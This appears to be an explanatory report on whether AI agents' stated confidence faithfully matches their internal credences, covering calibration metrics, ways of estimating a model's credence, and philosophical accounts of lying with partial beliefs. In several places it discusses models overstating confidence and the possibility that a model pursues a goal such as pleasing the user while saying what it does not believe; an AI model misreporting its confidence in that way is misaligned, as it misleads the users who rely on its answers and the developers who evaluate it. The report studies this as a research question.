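# Whether an AI agent's stated uncertainty matches its own credences

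## Credence, stated confidence and accuracy

Large language models generate text and power both chatbots such as ChatGPT and AI agents, which search the web, run code and carry out tasks with little supervision. Their answers often express a degree of confidence. A model may call a diagnosis "possible", add "I think" to a date, or put a forecast at 70%. Readers naturally take such wording as a report of how sure the model is. They are right only if the model has some degree of confidence and its words match it. Whether the words match is a separate question from whether the answer is true, and much of the confusion about uncertainty in these models comes from conflating the two.

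### Credence

Titelbaum's *Precise Credences* defines credences as numerical degrees of confidence, which by convention run from 0 to 1. A credence of 1 usually means certainty that a proposition is true, 0 means certainty that it is false, and 0.5 means an even balance. A person can have a credence above 0.5 in a proposition without believing it. In Titelbaum's example, set on a summer day with no classes to teach, someone can be more confident than not that they will go in to the office tomorrow, but not yet believe that they will. Everyday belief is all or nothing, while credences put a number on how strongly someone believes something. In the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, Sophia believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria, and she believes this more strongly than she believes that Vienna has more people than Budapest.

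On the standard view, rational credences obey the rules of probability, so a rational person with credence 0.7 in rain has credence 0.3 in no rain. Credences also affect how people act. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's credence in an event as the rate at which the person would bet on it. But betting behaviour proved too changeable to define credence, and philosophers now tend to treat it as one of several signs of a credence.

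Titelbaum reports that most theorists also hold that the number is part of the attitude, not part of what is believed. A child can be fairly confident that it will rain without having any concept of probability. The distinction matters for interpreting an agent's output, because "there is a 70% chance of rain" may express the speaker's own confidence or repeat a weather service's figure that the speaker half distrusts.

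### Faithfulness and calibration

When an agent qualifies an answer, three quantities can be compared: its credence in the answer, the confidence it states, and how often answers of that sort are right. Faithfulness is agreement between stated confidence and credence, while calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the usual example of a calibrated weather forecaster, for whom it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

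An agent's stated confidence can match its credences without matching its accuracy, and vice versa. Suppose an agent answers a hundred questions, has a credence of 0.7 in every answer, and gets fifty right. If it says "70%" each time, its statements are faithful to its credences but miscalibrated. Saying "50%" each time would be calibrated and would tell readers how often the answers are right, but it would be unfaithful because it would misreport the agent's credences.

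This conflict ends if the agent corrects its own credence. An agent that knew it got half of such questions right would have good reason to lower its credence to 0.5, and "50%" would then be both faithful and calibrated. The conflict remains if the agent does not accept the correction, or if the correction comes from outside, for example from a developer who rescales the numbers afterwards.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, imagine a model that has learned from conspiracy channels and is very confident of a falsehood. Calibration may require the model to hedge the claim heavily even though it is sure. They also argue that a calibrated model has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that cannot do this would have to hedge all its answers equally, which would make the hedges useless. They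 say that a model's own uncertainty, in principle, is always available to it. This last step is weaker than the thought experiment, because whether a model can read off its own uncertainty needs to be tested.

Someone deciding whether to take a pill will care more about whether an agent's stated confidence is calibrated than whether it matches the agent's credences, because a faithful report from a confidently mistaken agent does not help them. Such a report is useful to someone trying to find out what the agent has got wrong. Developers also need to distinguish calibration from faithfulness to know what to repair. An agent whose "90%" claims are true only 60% of the time may have bad credences that it reports truthfully, or sensible credences that it exaggerates. Better evidence would help correct bad credences but do little to reduce exaggeration.

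The research literature uses these terms less consistently. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, use "faithful calibration" for what this report calls faithfulness, and observe that most existing work on calibration examines whether confidence tracks correctness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, reserve "calibration" for comparisons with correctness, which is the safer usage.

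### Ways of conveying uncertainty

A number is the most explicit way to state confidence. More often, an answer contains a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens or grades an assertion, such as "possibly", "I believe" or "it is likely that". A speaker can also express uncertainty without a hedge, by making a vaguer claim (the 1960s instead of 1961) or declining to answer. Yona and colleagues point to alternatives such as "either x or y", which show that the speaker is not sure of x without showing how confident they are in each.

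An agent that says "I don't know" reveals less about its credence than it seems to, because how sure it must be before answering depends on the penalty for a mistake. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked models for their confidence in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. An agent with credence p in its answer expects p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points from answering, which is above zero only when p exceeds two thirds. If an agent that maximizes its expected score passes, its credence is therefore below about 0.67. If a wrong answer lost 9 points instead, the threshold would be 0.9.

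An assertion without a hedge still conveys a confidence, usually a high one, so it can still misstate the agent's credence. When Yona and colleagues asked a model who produced the film *No Clue*, it answered Carl Bessai. Under a prompt that called for hedging where it was uncertain, it gave the same name after the words "I'm not certain, but I believe". A reader would give the claim a lower probability in the second answer. Yona and colleagues define the decisiveness of an assertion as the probability a reader would give it, judging only from the response, so every assertion gets a value between 0 and 1 whether or not it contains a hedge. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, likewise count the absence of a hedge as a marker.

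### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process (Barolo, *From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). In a toy example from *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the text "The dog chased" gives "cat" a probability of 0.66, "ball" 0.24 and "car" 0.10. The model normally selects the token by a random draw, called sampling, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Halving it in the toy example raises the probability of "cat" to almost 0.9.

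A language model passes text through many layers of simple processing units, and the numbers these units compute are its activations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how training shapes them. In pre-training, developers adjust the strengths of the connections between units until the model predicts huge amounts of text well. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of requests with good responses. Reinforcement learning then rewards outputs that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or that pass an automatic check, such as a correct answer in mathematics.

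A next-token probability is not in general a credence. In Barolo's example, a model gives "participants" a probability of 8% after "The study found that". The figure is low because the sentence could continue in many ways, not because the model doubts a claim. When a model states its confidence as "70%", that number is also made of sampled tokens. The way the model generates text does not force the number to agree with anything else in the network, so any agreement is a result of training.

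### Measuring the match

Researchers use several statistics to compare confidence with correctness, or one kind of confidence with another. Suppose an agent answers ten questions. On five of them its credence in its answer is 0.8, and it gets four right. On the other five its credence is 0.4, and it gets two right. Its credences are therefore perfectly calibrated, and its overall accuracy is 60%. To show what each statistic measures, the table gives the scores for three ways the agent might report its confidence.

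| What the agent states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Average gap from credence | Correlation with credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its credence (80% or 40%) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| "60%" every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.20 | undefined |
| 20 points too much (100% or 60%) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin it takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and it averages these differences with each bin weighted by its size:

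ECE = Σ [n(b) / N] × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is the average confidence in the bin. An ECE of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin. The agent that adds 20 points is off by 0.20 in both bins. The result depends on how the bins are chosen. Pavlovic sorts nine predictions into five bins and gets an ECE of 0.104. With ten bins, the same predictions give an ECE above 0.17.

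The table's middle row shows a larger weakness. An agent that states 60% confidence in every answer has a perfect ECE, even though its stated confidence never matches its credence and doesn't help a reader tell good answers from bad.

Something close to this happens with real models. Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence signals from small open-weight models on 842 questions, which the models answered correctly about 28% of the time. Confidence taken from the verbal labels had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, better than the 0.070 for agreement among repeated answers. Its ECE was low because it stayed near the overall success rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the calibrated verbal score never rose above 0.50. But agreement among repeated answers was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

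The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and an agent expects its best score by stating its true credence. The score equals the squared calibration error, plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are, minus a term for how well stated confidence separates likely from unlikely answers. In the table, the unpredictability term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Honest reporting gives a separation term of 0.04 and a score of 0.20. Saying "60%" throughout reduces the separation term to zero, which gives a score of 0.24. Adding 20 points keeps the separation term at 0.04 but adds a squared calibration error of 0.04, so the score is also 0.24. A Brier score alone therefore does not show whether an agent's fault is poor calibration or poor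 separation.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain it as how often one would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties count half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies. The ten answers contain 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. Under honest reporting, the right answer ranks higher in 12, the two tie in 10 and the wrong answer ranks higher in 2, which gives (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. A constant "60%" ties every pair and scores 0.5, the same as chance. Adding 20 points doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC does not detect the exaggeration.

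None of these three statistics uses the agent's credences, so an agent could do well on all of them by consulting a good table of its past results while misreporting its credences. Measuring faithfulness requires comparing stated confidence with credence directly, and the simplest measure is the average gap between them. Yona and colleagues subtract that gap from 1, so that a perfect match scores 1.

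The other common comparison is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line, while Spearman's measures only how closely the two quantities agree on the order of the cases. Correlation is unaffected by a constant exaggeration, as the bottom row shows. It is undefined when an agent's statements never vary and less informative when they barely vary. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, 13,121 of 15,000 numerical reports were 90 or higher, and the Spearman correlation between those numbers and the verbal labels was 0.13, far below the 0.60 threshold they had set in advance for a stable signal. Zhang and colleagues therefore report correlation, closeness in size and calibration separately.

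A real model's credences can't be observed directly, so experimenters measure a stand-in, the model's internal confidence, and the choice of stand-in can change the result. Gani and colleagues tested one model on mathematical olympiad problems and obtained an average internal confidence of 0.73 from repeated sampling, 0.76 from a method that uses activations, and 0.91 from token probabilities. The average decisiveness of the model's wording was 0.83, which is overconfident by the first two measures and underconfident by the third.

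## Whether a language model has credences to report

A statement of confidence can be faithful only if the speaker has a credence for it to match. Hedged language is weak evidence that a language model has credences, because a model trained on human text would write "probably" and "I think" whether or not it had them.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims. The first is that researchers who say a model is 75% confident generally mean it literally. The second is that models plausibly have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. The third is that even if models have credences, the usual techniques may fail to track them, in which case most published figures for a model's confidence could be false.

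### What researchers attribute to a model

There are two obvious ways to read talk of model confidence less literally. It could be shorthand for next-token probabilities, though this doesn't fit how researchers also attribute confidence about matters such as who directed a film. Or it could refer to a useful number that engineers extract from the model and tune until it is calibrated, with no claim about the model's state. Keeling and Street answer that researchers often say they want models to be honest, including about their own states. Stephanie Lin and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, which is a concern only if the model's own confidence is something more than a calibrated number.

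This is good evidence of what researchers intend to measure, but it can't show that they have measured it. Someone who only needs a usable number can do without the literal reading, but the question of faithfulness depends on it, because a model can't misreport a credence it doesn't have.

On a literal reading, a credence is a mental state that combines with an agent's goals to cause its behaviour. If models had credences in this sense, they would have the same kind of state as people, realised in computation instead of neurons. The simplest way to allow for this is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays and not by what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism about credences may deny that models have them, whatever the experiments find.

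### Self-report and repeated sampling

The most direct way to measure a model's credence is to ask for it. A researcher prompts the model with "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" and takes the answer, say 75%, as the credence. Keeling and Street object that the figure is randomly sampled, so another run might give a different number. Averaging many runs would reduce that problem, but two others remain. Models learn to imitate people's reports of confidence, so the figure may come from imitation rather than from a credence. And a study of faithfulness tests whether self-reports match credences, so it cannot use those same self-reports to measure the credences.

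Sampling consistency estimates a model's credence without asking how confident it is. The researcher asks the model the same factual question many times and counts how often the answers agree. If 95 of 100 answers name David Fincher, the estimated credence in that answer is 0.95. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, the estimate for Fincher is 0.40.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, summarises the spread of such answers. It first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Fincher" and "It was David Fincher" count together, and then computes

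H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of probability that falls on meaning c. The 40/35/25 split has an entropy of 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three meanings. A 95/5 split has an entropy of 0.20. Entropy describes how unsettled the model's answers to a question are. It isn't itself a credence in any one answer, and two quite different sets of credences can have the same entropy.

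Both measures depend on settings that the user chooses. A model computes a raw score x for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p(k) = exp(x(k)/T) / Σ exp(x(i)/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose a model gives "yes" 0.70 and "no" 0.30 at temperature 1. At temperature 2 the same scores give "yes" only 0.60. The model's credence presumably did not change when the user moved a dial. Many systems also sample only from the most probable tokens, and a strict enough cut-off makes the model repeat one answer every time.

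Keeling and Street suggest avoiding this problem by sampling from all tokens, without a cut-off, at the temperature at which the model was trained, typically 1. They still find no positive account of why the spread of answers should reveal a credence. It might not, because an agent that has credence 0.6 in Fincher and wants to be right should answer "Fincher" every time, which would make its sampling consistency 1. Training that rewards correct answers pushes a model towards this behaviour, so consistency may rise with training while credence stays the same.

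### Token probability and the "yes" answer

A researcher can also read the model's output probabilities directly, such as the probability of "yes" after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" These probabilities are assigned to tokens, so the researcher needs a rule that connects them to credences, which are assigned to propositions.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose such a rule. Taking the probability of "yes" alone would set the credence too low, because the model might also agree by saying "sure" or "indeed". So they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more". This total is still too low, since some probability goes to replies that avoid the question. They therefore divide by the total for assent and dissent together:

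cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the probability that the model assents when asked whether p is the case, and ds(p) is the probability that it dissents. They suggest that the words "yes" and "no" alone may give a good enough approximation in practice.

Keeling and Street consider almost the same formula and reject it. The formula leaves out tokens such as "triangle" because they express no attitude to the proposition, but it also leaves out "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which do. Suppose a model gives "possibly" a probability of 0.90, "yes" 0.04 and "no" 0.01. The formula discards nearly everything the model is disposed to say and returns a credence of 0.80. Including the hedges is no easier, because there is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of saying "yes" with a 12% chance of saying "probably" into one number. The wording of the question also matters. "Is it true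 that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can produce different probabilities from the shorter question, and there is no basis for treating either wording as the right one.

Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged replies when defining a model's credence because they hold that an agent should say "I am certain" only if its credence is very high. If hedged replies helped to define the credence, testing whether hedges faithfully report credences would be partly circular. Excluding them avoids this circularity but ignores what may be the model's most natural reply.

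The paper also limits the rule to what it calls revealed belief. If a model says "yes" while believing "no", the rule would assign it a high credence in a claim it disbelieves. The rule therefore assumes that plain yes-or-no answers are sincere and tests hedges against them, so it cannot detect insincere plain answers.

Hofweber and colleagues also do not think that the formula gives every language model beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but imagining oneself as a head chef is not defective just because one isn't a head chef. In a model trained only to predict text, an internal state does its job if it improves the predictions, even if it is false. They therefore deny that such models in general have beliefs, but think that training for truthfulness, which can include human ratings of answers, can make these states aim at truth. This step is open to question, and they concede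 that raters reward what they believe to be true, which connects the states to the truth less directly.

### Probes and standards for belief

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations rather than its answers. Researchers give the model sentences they know to be true or false, record the activations, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. They then apply the probe to the activations from new sentences and treat its output as the model's degree of belief.

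In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) see advantages in examining a model's internals. Researchers can offer a person a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true to learn which the person thinks is more likely. A model cannot receive the dollar and may not care about it, so experiments on models' choices need a substitute. But researchers can inspect and alter every number in a network, while they have no comparable access to a brain.

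A probe's main weakness is that it may detect something other than belief. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false sentences with high accuracy, but none of their sentences were negated. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones. This is evidence against the probes, but the model may still have had a better representation of truth that they missed.

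Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards that a representation should meet, each to a degree, before anyone calls it belief-like:

- Accuracy: on questions where the model should know the answer, the representation mostly gets it right.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and probability, survives rewording, and extends to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
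- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation in deciding what to output.

No standard is enough by itself. A measure that tracked whether a claim is "true and easy to verify online" would pass a test of accuracy on well-known facts, and so would one that tracked whether it is "believed by most Westerners". A researcher can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a credence of 0.5 that it is even should go with a credence of 0.5 that it is odd. But many things other than belief are also coherent, including what is true in some imaginary world.

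Testing whether a representation meets the standard of use requires an intervention. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true, then altered the activations that seemed to represent truth and checked how its answers changed. If the answers get systematically worse, the model was probably using those activations. Such a test is harder to devise for belief than for grammar. Changing a word's representation from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are" as the next word, but the effect of changing a belief also depends on the agent's aims.

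The evidence was least encouraging for the standard of uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in the activations that separated true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a partly practical standard, since better tools might reveal a common pattern in representations that now look inconsistent.

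### The case for belief-like states

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that models have internal representations of the world. They look for evidence that models meet the conditions philosophers have placed on representation. Under these conditions, the internal states should carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and exist because some selective process favoured them.

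Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without being given the rules or shown a board. Researchers could still use probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The model also played well in a quarter of the game that its training data had left out, so it had not simply memorised games.

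Evidence about graded confidence is rarer, and the best of it comes from Shai and colleagues (2024). They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on symbols generated by processes with hidden states. An ideal observer would assign a probability to each hidden state and update it with every symbol. The networks' activations encoded these probabilities in an orderly geometric arrangement, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe as, in effect, a representation of the network's credences. This is much closer to a credence than a true-or-false tag, but the processes were artificial. A network that represents probabilities for the states of such a process might not represent one for whether Vienna has more people than Budapest.

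Sceptics reply that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", trained to predict words and not to represent anything. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be a good way to predict words, as understanding physics helps to predict the next line of a physics textbook. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth about many things. Another objection is that words mean nothing to a system that has never seen what they stand for. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause the text written about them, and that many models now also take in images.

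A sceptic can accept these replies' defence of representation and still deny that models have credences. Keeling and Street point out that activations could predict whether a proposition is true without being belief-like. If the strength of a model's desires happened to correlate with the truth of propositions, a probe would succeed just as well. Even a belief-like state might lack the numerical degree of confidence that would make it a credence. Some of the evidence can also be interpreted more modestly, as other researchers suggest that Othello-GPT works out its moves with thousands of narrow rules.

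Goldstein and Levinstein themselves regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. A slight change to a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to attribute a single set of beliefs to the model. They offer two possible replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and often say what it does not believe.

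Either reply affects how credences can be measured. If each conversation is a new agent, then asking a question in a hundred fresh conversations polls a hundred agents, and sampling consistency measures how much they agree rather than how confident any one of them is. If models say things they do not believe, every proxy for credence that relies on their answers is suspect. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have full beliefs.

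### Obedience to the probability axioms

If a model's confidences are rational credences, they should be consistent with one another. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested this on 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. One task was to say whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and, separately, whether it was true that it did not. The two probabilities of "yes" should sum to 1.

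They put the questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, and to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For Qwen they took two readings. One was the probability of "yes" as the first token, divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The other was the probability the model stated when asked for one. The first-token reading is almost the same as Hofweber and colleagues' yes-or-no approximation, except that the prompt told the model to answer in one word.

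| Reading | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average direction | "No" to both, of 480 pairs | "Yes" to both, of 480 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | −0.264 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | +0.054 | 10 | 47 |
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 1 | 31 |

Judging by its first-token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in two out of five pairs. For the label "entailment", it gave an average probability of 0.11 to the statement that the label applied and 0.42 to the statement that it did not. Qwen rejected both statements less often where it seemed most confident, but the sum of the two probabilities was almost as far from 1 there as elsewhere. The probabilities Qwen stated were more consistent with each other, but they were crude, with 70% of them either 0.95 or 0.05.

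An agent whose credences in a statement and its negation don't sum to 1 is less accurate than it could be. If an agent has credences of 0.11 in a statement and 0.42 in its negation, the squared errors add up to 0.97 if the statement is true and 0.35 if it is false. Credences of 0.345 and 0.655, which sum to 1, give totals of 0.86 and 0.24, so they are closer to the truth in both cases. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Hofweber and colleagues apply this result to models that aim at the truth.

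Qwen's incoherent answers do not show that it has no credences. Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a requirement of rationality, not as part of their definition of credence, and people's probability judgements are also incoherent. But the less coherent the numbers are, the less useful it is to call them credences. Coherence alone would not show that Qwen has credences either. Li and colleagues note that a system that always answered one third for a label and two thirds for its negation would pass every coherence test, though its answers would contain no information about the item.

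The result also comes from only one model, run without step-by-step reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed almost perfectly to 1.

### Response to evidence

Credences should also change with evidence. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a mental state is a belief only if the subject can revise it in response to strong counter-evidence. A model's connection strengths stay fixed after training, but the model can still respond to information in a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein think this is enough to meet Helton's requirement.

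Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether and how passages of evidence changed the confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models. They measured confidence by self-report, token probability and sampling. Good evidence for an answer should raise confidence, contrary evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged.

Good evidence raised confidence on all three measures. On science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence rose from 0.925 without evidence to 0.986 with it. A passage from a different question, which should have made no difference, lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence to 0.861 and GPT-3.5's from 0.851 to 0.714. Passages from a different field affected the models less. Conflicting evidence had no consistent effect on confidence, though it made the answers less accurate.

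The failure with irrelevant passages is more telling, because the failure with conflicting ones could occur even in a model that updates its credences properly. Kim and colleagues averaged models' confidence in whatever answer they gave, and the answer could change with the evidence. In their illustration, a model asked which part of an animal cell converts food into energy answers "mitochondria" with confidence 0.9. After reading that animals use chloroplasts, it answers "chloroplasts" with confidence 0.8. The recorded confidence barely changes, but the model's confidence in mitochondria may have fallen sharply, as it should if the model trusts the passage. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 after misleading evidence while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%, which is what one would expect if it had adopted the wrong answers. A better test would measure confidence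 in the same proposition before and after the model reads the evidence.

The measures also diverged when Kim and colleagues compared stronger evidence for an answer, such as a reputable source, with weaker evidence for the same answer, such as an anonymous post. Stated confidence and sampling consistency were higher with the stronger evidence, but token probability was not reliably higher.

Hofweber and colleagues report related work in which they trained a new model on partly synthetic text and then edited its beliefs. The edited beliefs fell far short of what an ideal reasoner would believe after learning the new fact. Because the editing altered the network itself, we can learn more from this about the editing methods than about how a model weighs evidence that it reads.

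### When the stand-ins disagree

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in an answer, but its token probability is 70% and its sampling consistency is 95%. The model may be misreporting its credence, or one of the measures may be inaccurate, so the experimenter cannot yet say that the model is exaggerating.

The coherence results give a rough size for the second possibility. If Qwen has credences that obey the axioms, and its first-token probabilities for each pair miss a sum of 1 by 0.293 on average, those probabilities must differ from the credences by at least half as much, about 0.15 per answer on average. Error in the first-token probabilities could therefore account for the entire 0.10 gap between them and Qwen's stated confidence. On the same assumption, the stated probabilities must be off by at least 0.06, so the first-token probabilities are not automatically more accurate because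 they are read from deeper in the model.

Agreement among stand-ins for credence helps, but less than it seems to, because some of them are closely related. When one-word answers are sampled repeatedly at temperature 1 without a cut-off, their frequencies approach the token probabilities, so these two measures are nearly the same. A probe or a choice experiment is a more independent check. If stated confidence is well above every stand-in, including one that does not rely on output probabilities, it is reasonable to conclude that the model overstates its confidence. If some stand-ins are above stated confidence and others below it, as they were for Gani and colleagues' olympiad problems, even the direction of the error is unknown. The experimenter can then report only that stated confidence is above one named measure and below another.

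Experimenters can narrow the possibilities by rewording the question, asking about the negation, supplying strong evidence for a fixed proposition, or altering the model's activations and checking whether its answers change accordingly. A stand-in measure that stays stable under rewording and moves with the evidence is more likely to track a credence than one that does the reverse. If no such measure stays stable, the model may have no single credence in the proposition, and its "70%" would then be neither faithful nor unfaithful.

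## When a report of uncertainty is honest

If an agent has a credence, an honest report of its uncertainty seems to be one that matches that credence. Philosophers have mostly studied the narrower question of what makes a statement a lie, and most of them have treated belief as all or nothing. Those who consider partial belief disagree about whether the fault in a lie is that it misrepresents the speaker's state of mind or that it damages the hearer's. The difference matters for AI agents because an agent can mislead a reader with a true statement and can make a reader's credence more accurate with a false one.

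### Lying without full disbelief

On the standard definition, a speaker lies by asserting something they believe to be false. Marsili gives a counterexample in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*. Kermit has a credence of 0.25 that there are chocolate cookies in the jar, and he tells Elmo that there are. Kermit is lying, but he only thinks it likely that there are none and doesn't fully believe it.

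The philosopher Thomas Carson suggested two ways to repair the definition, and Marsili rejects both in *Lying and Certainty*. The stricter version requires the speaker to think the claim is at least probably false. If "probably" means a credence of about 0.75, a speaker who is 60% sure that the claim is false is not lying, and it is hard to see why not. The looser version requires only that the speaker does not believe the claim. Under this version, a politician who says something because it is convenient, without ever considering whether it is true, is lying. Harry Frankfurt called this kind of talk bullshit. Marsili thinks it is misleading but not a lie, because the speaker has no opinion to misrepresent.

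Marsili's own proposal, the comparative insincerity condition, falls between the two. Under it, a speaker lies only if they are more confident that the claim is false than that it is true, which means a credence below 0.5. In *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, Marsili (2014) doubts that anyone notices the difference between 0.49 and 0.51, and accepts that cases near the middle are borderline.

### Damage to the hearer

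In *Lying, risk and accuracy*, Krauss (2017) argues that liars are blameworthy because they knowingly put the accuracy of their hearers' credences at risk, and people need accurate credences to get what they want. A definition of lying that requires full disbelief is therefore like a definition of theft that requires the stolen goods to be worth at least $100. Both exclude people who do the same kind of wrong on a smaller scale.

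Krauss therefore replaces the belief requirement with a worse-off requirement. An assertion is a lie only if the speaker expects a hearer who trusts it to end up with a less accurate credence in the claim. The speaker has to judge this from their own credence because they have no better estimate.

Krauss does not settle on one measure of accuracy, but squared error, which the Brier score also uses, makes the idea easy to calculate. A speaker with credence c expects a hearer with credence x to have an error of

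c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x² = (x − c)² + c(1 − c)

The last term is the same whatever the hearer thinks. If the assertion moves the hearer from h to x, the expected damage is therefore

D = (x − c)² − (h − c)²

The expected damage is positive whenever the hearer ends up further from the speaker's credence than they started. If Kermit's credence is 0.25 and his assertion moves Elmo's from 0.4 to 1, the expected damage is (1 − 0.25)² − (0.4 − 0.25)² = 0.5625 − 0.0225 = 0.54.

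Marsili and Krauss agree about Kermit but disagree about a speaker with a credence of 0.51 who flatly asserts a claim to someone with a credence of 0.5. If the hearer trusts the speaker and moves to 0.8, the expected damage is about 0.08. Krauss thinks this speaker is blameworthy in the same way as a liar. On Marsili's condition, the speaker isn't lying, because they think the claim is slightly more likely to be true than false.

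Matthew Benton replied to Krauss in 2018 with two counterexamples, which Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer restate in *Lying, more or less*. In one, A is certain that a claim is true, knows that B is certain it is false, and tells B that it is false. A is obviously lying, but doesn't expect to make B's credence less accurate, because it is already as inaccurate as it could be. In the other, A and B both have a credence of 0.8 in a claim, and A asserts it, expecting B to become more confident. That would move B away from the credence A considers right, so A's sincere remark meets Krauss's requirement for lying. Krauss could exclude this case by adding an intention to deceive, but deliberately leaves open whether lying requires one.

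Marsili uses the first kind of case to argue that a definition has to pick out the right statements before it can explain what is wrong with them. If some lies do no expected damage, expected damage can't be what makes all lies wrong. Marsili proposes instead that every lie breaks a norm of sincerity, and breaks it more severely the more confident the speaker is that the claim is false. Most lies are also attempts to deceive, which is a separate wrong, and Krauss's measure is a reasonable guide to how bad that wrong is.

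This division of labour works better than either account alone. Trpin and colleagues take a similar approach when they blame the speaker with a credence of 0.51 for misleading the hearer but not for lying. A user who relies on an agent's exaggerated claim is just as badly off whether or not the claim counts as a lie.

### Strength of assertion

The examples so far are flat assertions, but speakers also choose how strongly to assert something. "I think" and "I'm not sure" weaken an assertion, while "definitely" and "I swear" strengthen it. *Gradual Lies* (Jung, 2026) proposes defining the degree of a lie as the strength of the assertion minus the strength of the belief.

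Jung prefers this account to Krauss's, which Jung thinks cannot handle bald-faced lies. Nobody is expected to believe such lies, so they leave nobody worse off. This objection overlooks that Krauss's requirement is about what would happen if the hearer did trust the speaker. Krauss included that condition specifically so that bald-faced lies could count.

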